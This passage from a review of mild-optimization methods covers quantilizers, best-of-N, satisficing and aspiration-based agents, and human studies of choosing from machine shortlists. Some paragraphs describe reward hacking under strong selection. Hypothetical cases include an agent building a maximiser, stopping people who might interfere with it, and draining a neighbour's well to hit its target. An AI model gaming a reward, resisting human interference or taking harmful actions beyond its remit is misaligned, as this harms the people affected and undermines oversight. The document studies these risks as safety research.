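Best-of-N is closely related to quantilization. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N candidates, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-10 takes the catastrophic action about 1% of the time, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Best-of-10 has an average score of 91, compared with 95 for the quantilizer. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers get the highest score for a given cap on how much any action's base probability can be multiplied. With 75 candidates, the chance of catastrophe rises to 7.2%.

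*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies what happens to the true reward as a program selects more strongly on an imperfect score. For a broad family of methods, it finds four possible patterns: the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, falls and then recovers, or rises and then falls. In the last case, which the table of quantilizers also shows, the designer should stop at the peak. Finding the peak requires some measurements of the true reward, which was hard to specify to begin with. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small calibration sample with true rewards to set the weight of each of several models. This is practical when people can carefully judge a few answers but not all of them.

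*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidates (N) grew, selection increasingly favoured those with overestimated scores. With N fixed at 75, the paper also tests "soft" selection, which spreads the probability of being chosen over several high-scoring candidates. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of cases. The better soft settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

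Another option is to correct the scores and then take the highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. Suppose one answer scores 9 with an uncertainty of 4, and another scores 8 with an uncertainty of 1. If the penalty is half the uncertainty, their corrected scores are 7 and 7.5, so the second answer now ranks higher. This can keep more of the performance than random selection, but only if the uncertainty estimate is high for answers that exploit the reward model, because an exploit that looks typical would get no penalty.

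These experiments test methods similar to the quantilizer on single answers and simple robot tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses quantilizers among other ways to limit optimisation, and reports that researchers had not tested most of these approaches in frontier AI systems.

### Good enough can still be extreme

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficer has an aspiration level, which sets how good an option must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version that takes the first action whose value exceeds this level.

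This doesn't exclude the extreme action. With a threshold of 90 in the earlier example, about 100 actions are acceptable, including the catastrophic one. If the program examines actions in random order, it takes the catastrophic one 1% of the time, like the quantilizer. If it examines the most promising actions first, as an efficient search often would, it takes the catastrophic one every time. The danger depends on the search order, which the definition doesn't specify.

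A satisficer may also build or hire a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to exceed a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That condition may not hold for long, because people already hand many decisions to optimisation software, and a base distribution drawn from their behaviour would include those choices.

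Setting the threshold too high can also keep a program from settling on an action. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds this with a learning rule that values each action by its share of past trials times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the threshold, or aspiration level. Suppose the program has tried action A 60% of the time, with an average reward of 0.7, and action B 40% of the time, with an average of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, A's value is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the program stays with A. At a threshold of 0.9, every reward falls short, and each further trial of an action makes its value more negative, so the program keeps switching.

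### Aiming for a target

An agent whose goal has an upper limit as well as a lower one can fail by overshooting. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with such goals. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's working notes, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the algorithm and its proof.

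The user specifies one or more quantities and a range of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. A higher total is not necessarily better. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

The simplest case has a single quantity. Suppose a pump can add 0, 20 or 40 litres to a pond on each of two days, and the user wants an expected total of 38 to 42 litres. A maximiser would add 80 litres, and so might a satisficer that had to add at least 38. For each action, the aspiration-based agent first calculates the range of totals that would remain possible. It then narrows the target interval, here to half its width, and shifts it as little as possible to fit within that range.

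| First day | Totals still possible | Aim for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 litres | 0 to 40 | 38 to 40 |
| 20 litres | 20 to 60 | 39 to 41 |
| 40 litres | 40 to 80 | 40 to 42 |

All three aims lie between 38 and 42, so the agent can take any of the three actions and correct for it on the second day. If a freely chosen action would miss the aim, the agent picks at random between that action and one that misses in the other direction, with probabilities that bring the average back into range. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always falls in the aspiration set if the aim is achievable and the model of the environment is correct.

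Narrowing the aim gives the agent more freedom now but less later. If it pumps nothing on the first day, it has to pump 40 litres on the second. A wider aim would leave more options for the second day, but might prevent the agent from choosing with certainty to pump nothing on the first.

When several actions meet the same aim, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them, as a doctor might choose among near-equal treatments by their side effects. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total reward less variable or that stay close to a trusted default policy. Another criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. In a world without chance events, this is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent. An agent with keys to ten rooms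 would therefore score higher, and be considered riskier, than one with a key to a single room.

They advise against simply minimising these criteria, because a safety measure can be wrong too. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions that look safer. They add that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a useful precaution, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

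The guarantee covers only the average. Tossing a coin between pumping nothing and pumping 80 litres gives an expected total of 40 litres, which meets the aspiration even though both outcomes are bad. The preference for low variability addresses this, but it may also give the agent an incentive to stop anything, including people, that might interfere with the pump and make the total less predictable.

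A moderate target also doesn't rule out extreme methods. The agent could deliver exactly 40 litres by draining a neighbour's well, unless the user had included the well among the quantities or one of the safety criteria happened to penalise the plan. The user can add undesirable events to the aspiration set, for example by limiting the probability of each to 1%, but has to list them, as the designer of a shield does.

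The method needs a complete model of the environment, and no state in that environment can recur. Dima and colleagues report preliminary signs that an agent with a single quantity can learn without such a model. Their numerical experiments used small random environments to measure how much computation the method needs. They did not test whether the safety criteria prevent harm when the user's goal leaves out something important.

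## People choosing from a machine's shortlist: two games and clinical studies

A set of acceptable actions is useful only if people choose well from it, and records and simulations cannot show whether they do. A few experiments have given people a program's shortlist and measured how well they did. Two used games, one used distorted photographs, and in the fourth, doctors said how they would treat sepsis.

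### Hunting for words in Wikipedia

Milani Fard and Pineau would have preferred to test their method on physicians, but considered such studies too costly and difficult, so they built a web game. The player receives a target word, such as "marriage", and moves around a version of Wikipedia for schools. When the player clicks a word, the game searches for it together with a keyword from the current page and opens one of the top eight results at random. The player has ten attempts to reach as many pages containing the target word as possible.

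The model of the game sorts the pages into 20 topics, which serve as the states. Each topic has 20 typical keywords, and an action is a click on a word from one of these lists. Milani Fard and Pineau estimated the transition probabilities from 200,000 clicks by a computer player.

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some played unaided, while others saw the words from a set-valued policy with ε = 0.1 highlighted. For comparison, a computer always took the single best action, clicking a random word from that action's list. The table gives the average number of pages reached that contained the target word.

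| Target word | Computer | Unaided players | Players with hints | p-value for hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Hints improved the results for the first three words by 15% to 36%, although the improvement for "military" would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four words. Players with hints also beat the computer on every word, by 16% to 40%. The worst-case rule had allowed for a loss of up to 10%, far worse than these players' actual results. They could read the page and guess which highlighted word would lead to the target, while the model's only input was the page's topic.

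The hints made no significant difference for "animal". The computer did much worse than unaided players on this word, which Milani Fard and Pineau attribute to a poor model. The poor hints did not lower the players' average, perhaps because players could ignore them.

The experiment supports giving people hints, but it cannot show that a set is better than a single recommendation, because no group of players received only the best action. Such a group would still have had some choice, since one action covers a list of 20 keywords. The benefit may have come from choosing a word within the best action, which a single-action policy would also allow.

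### Fighting a wildfire

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,600 online participants played 16,000 games. Each game shows a forest of 100 squares, some of them on fire. On every turn, the player puts out one burning square, and the remaining fires may spread to neighbouring squares. Squares with more trees catch fire more easily. The score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire ends.

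The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on 150,000 games. On each turn, the program rescales the network's estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then permits every burning square that scores at least 1 − ε. The player must choose one of these squares, unlike in the Wikipedia game, where the player could ignore the hints.

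Here ε is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst actions, so a permitted action need not be nearly as good as the best. Suppose one of three burning squares can be put out, and the three choices would lead to further losses of 20, 21 and 22 squares. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so at ε = 0.1 the program permits only the first action, although the others are almost as good. If the losses were 20, 23 and 60, the second action would score 0.925, and the program would permit it even though it loses three more squares than the best.

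The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each. Players did best at around ε = 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the network alone. The reward is minus the number of squares that catch fire, so if unaided players lost 50 squares on average, the network would lose about 36.0 and players with the best sets about 35.2. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the network.

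The difference between 36.0 and 35.2 is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers chose the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may be luck.

### Why the best setting cannot lose on average

At ε = 1, the program permits every action, so people play as they would unaided. At ε = 0, it permits essentially only the network's top choice, so the result is the same as if the network played alone. The designer can choose either setting, so the best setting must do at least as well on average as both.

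The guarantee would hold even if people always made the worst permitted choice, because the best setting would then be ε = 0. The evidence that people contribute something is therefore the 2.31% gain at an intermediate setting, not the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average over all players, so a very good player might do better without limits.

The designer has to find the best setting to benefit from the guarantee. Straitouri and colleagues search for it by testing the midpoint of each half of the range from 0 to 1. The search discards any part whose result is far below the best, splits the remaining parts in half, and tests them with more games.

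The search relies on small changes in ε having small effects. With a sharp cut-off, a tiny change could allow a new action in many games at once. The program therefore adds a small random amount to the scores of all actions except the best, so an action near the threshold is only sometimes allowed.

On the recorded results, this search found good settings with fewer games than one that tested all parts of the range equally. The researchers also prove a bound on how far the chosen setting can fall short, but at the experiment's settings, their formula for the probability that the bound fails gives a number above 1, so the proof provides no guarantee. One demonstration was allowed up to 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as the participants played. In medicine, a patient's whole course of treatment would count as one game, and the search would have to try poor settings on some patients to rule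 them out.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions. The most important difference from medicine is that the network and the players saw the same forest and wanted the same score, so players could improve on the network only by correcting its mistakes. A doctor may also know or care about something the model leaves out. The players were not experts in firefighting, and nobody suffered if they chose badly.

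As in the Wikipedia game, no group saw only one recommendation and was free to reject it. The network's own score is what a person would get by always following its top choice. A person who sees that choice and sometimes overrules it may do better.

### Should people be free to leave the set?

An earlier experiment, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), compared binding sets with optional ones. The 2,751 participants identified objects in distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers such as a dog, a boat or a clock. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and an image classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Conformal prediction turned the classifier's output into sets of possible answers.

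In the strict version, people had to choose an answer from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give an answer outside it. People were more accurate in the strict version at every setting where the sets were useful.

People can do worse when they are free to leave the set, even though a person who cannot leave it is certain to be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. Suppose the set contains the right answer for 95 of 100 photographs. Leaving the set can correct at most five answers, while leaving it for any of the other 95 photographs guarantees a wrong one. People who make that mistake six times when they would otherwise have been right lose more than they could gain. To benefit from being able to leave the set, people need to recognise when it omits the right answer.

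Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People chose the right answer when the set omitted it fewer times than they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. However, these errors include cases where a person picked a wrong answer from the set, which could also happen in the strict version. Counting only the errors of people who selected "Other" would test the explanation better. The strict version's higher accuracy doesn't depend on this comparison.

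A binding set is hard to reconcile with a doctor's discretion. When labelling a photograph, the person and the program are both looking for the one right answer. But a doctor may have reasons to leave the set that have nothing to do with the program's accuracy. For example, every permitted treatment for depression may include citalopram, which the patient cannot tolerate.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that automated systems already prevent pilots from taking certain actions. Those systems resemble the shields that engineers build from a model of a machine. A set of treatments learned from hospital records has much weaker support, because confounding can remove a good treatment from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested no domain experts and call for studies with people such as doctors.

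If the only aim is to make people's answers more accurate, the best set may omit the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. An imaginary expert never confuses the second with the third, but often confuses each of them with the first. With all three answers available, the expert is right 49% of the time. Removing the first raises this to 60%, because the expert is then right whenever the correct answer is the second or third.

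In medicine, this would mean hiding the most likely diagnosis because it distracts the doctor, who would then misdiagnose every patient with that condition. A near-equality set, by contrast, always includes the top-scoring action. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most helpful set is NP-hard and propose a faster approximate method.

### When users may ignore the advice

If people can reject advice, the best decision may not be the best thing to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a user who follows the program with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they did before:

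π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is current practice, and π_eff is what actually happens.

Their main example fits a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The doctor currently gives a familiar treatment with a total value of 0.50. The new treatment would raise this to 0.55 with the right follow-up, but the doctor's own follow-up does harm. With a discount factor of 0.5, the value of recommending the new treatment is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

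| How often the doctor follows the program | Total value |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.55 |

A doctor who follows the program half the time starts the new treatment for half the patients, then gives half of those the harmful follow-up. Recommending the new treatment helps only if the doctor follows the program more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, the program should recommend the familiar treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring the fact that users follow advice only some of the time can make results arbitrarily worse than current practice.

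Deviations can also help. In another version of the example, the doctor's follow-up is better than the program's. If the doctor follows the program half the time, the total value is 0.775, higher than with either policy alone. Mixing two policies can beat both only when neither is optimal for the model.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment that found both effects. Merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. Overriding raised profits on products at an early stage of growth, where the program had few past sales to learn from, and lowered them on products in decline.

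This work also gives a reason to think that a person can be free to choose without being offered a set of actions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any rate θ at which the user follows the program, there is a best recommendation that names one action in each state, and that existing algorithms can compute it efficiently. It is still best if the user follows the program at least that often but deviates at the most harmful moments. This assumption is milder than Milani Fard and Pineau's worst case, because a user who deviates returns to current practice instead of picking the worst available action.

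However, the model assumes that people either follow the advice or return to their old habits. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, some of the 24 clinicians instead adjusted parts of a single sepsis recommendation. The basic model also treats θ as fixed, although people might follow a program more often if it offered them a choice.

Optional sets have a similar weakness, because their worst-case guarantee holds only if the user stays inside the set at every decision. If a doctor chooses a new treatment from the set but later follows it up in a way that the set excludes, the result could be worse than the guarantee allows.

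### One recommendation, several options or a list to avoid

Some intensive-care clinicians say they would prefer options. Participants in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) thought colleagues would be more likely to accept advice worded as "options available to you" than as "you should do this". But one doctor worried that after seeing three options, they would think only about those three.

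Sivaraman and colleagues tested the effect on decisions in a randomised experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and vasopressors for four to six complex written cases of sepsis. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

The program estimated the risk of death under each treatment from the records of similar patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the program's advice in one of three forms. *Recommended Treatment* showed the treatment with the lowest estimated risk, *Options to Consider* showed the two or three treatments with the lowest risk, and *Options to Avoid* showed the one to three with the highest. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

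| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Offering several options did not improve the physicians' decisions. Those who saw one recommendation did best, but their lead was statistically significant only over the group shown treatments to avoid (p = 0.002). Their leads over the group shown several options (p = 0.14) and over unaided decisions (p = 0.077) could be due to chance.

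The last column also shows why requiring physicians to choose from the program's options would have been risky. The photograph classifier and the wildfire network both did better than unaided people, so limiting people to the machine's suggestions helped. But in these sepsis cases, the program did worse than unaided physicians. If physicians had always chosen from its two or three options, the expected share of optimal decisions would have fallen from 47.9% to 31.2%.

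The program had looked better on past records. In an evaluation on 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, its policy scored higher overall than the doctors' recorded treatment. For patients with many viable treatments, where a set would be most likely to offer a real choice, it scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

### What poor advice did

Poor advice affected the three groups differently. Physicians who saw one recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. With poor advice, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, such as the next level of fluid. The share of these choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor (p = 0.09), but fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good.

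Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think it explains why the physicians did so much better than the program. When the advice was poor, treatments close to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. That pattern depends on where the good treatments lay in six written cases. If a recommendation were wrong by several steps, adjusting it slightly would not be enough.

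Physicians shown several options chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% without advice, and showed no sign of telling good lists from poor ones. This fits the doctor's worry about considering only the options on the screen. When the list of treatments to avoid was poor, the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so the warnings steered them away from good treatments. A false red flag from dead-end discovery could have the same effect.

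The physicians' comments may explain why the single recommendation did better. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen one recommendation. Six described confusion or discomfort over conflicting suggestions, and five of them had seen several options. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the group shown treatments to avoid, 23 said they would rather be told what to do.

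The experiment is the most direct evidence here against the claim that doctors choose better from a set, but it did not test the sets that Tang and colleagues proposed. Physicians saw a short ranked list with no margin. A margin might have removed clearly worse options, although unreliable estimates would still have produced unreliable sets. The physicians also worked from written cases, with no patient to talk to, and the panel's ratings could not reflect how well a choice suited a particular patient's wishes.

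Another option is to let doctors look up the estimated risk of any treatment they are considering. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes sepsis interfaces that do this. The interfaces also show how often similar patients received the treatment, and whether its risk differs significantly from that of the alternatives. A doctor could then see whether two very different doses have similar estimated risks, and how many patients each estimate is based on.
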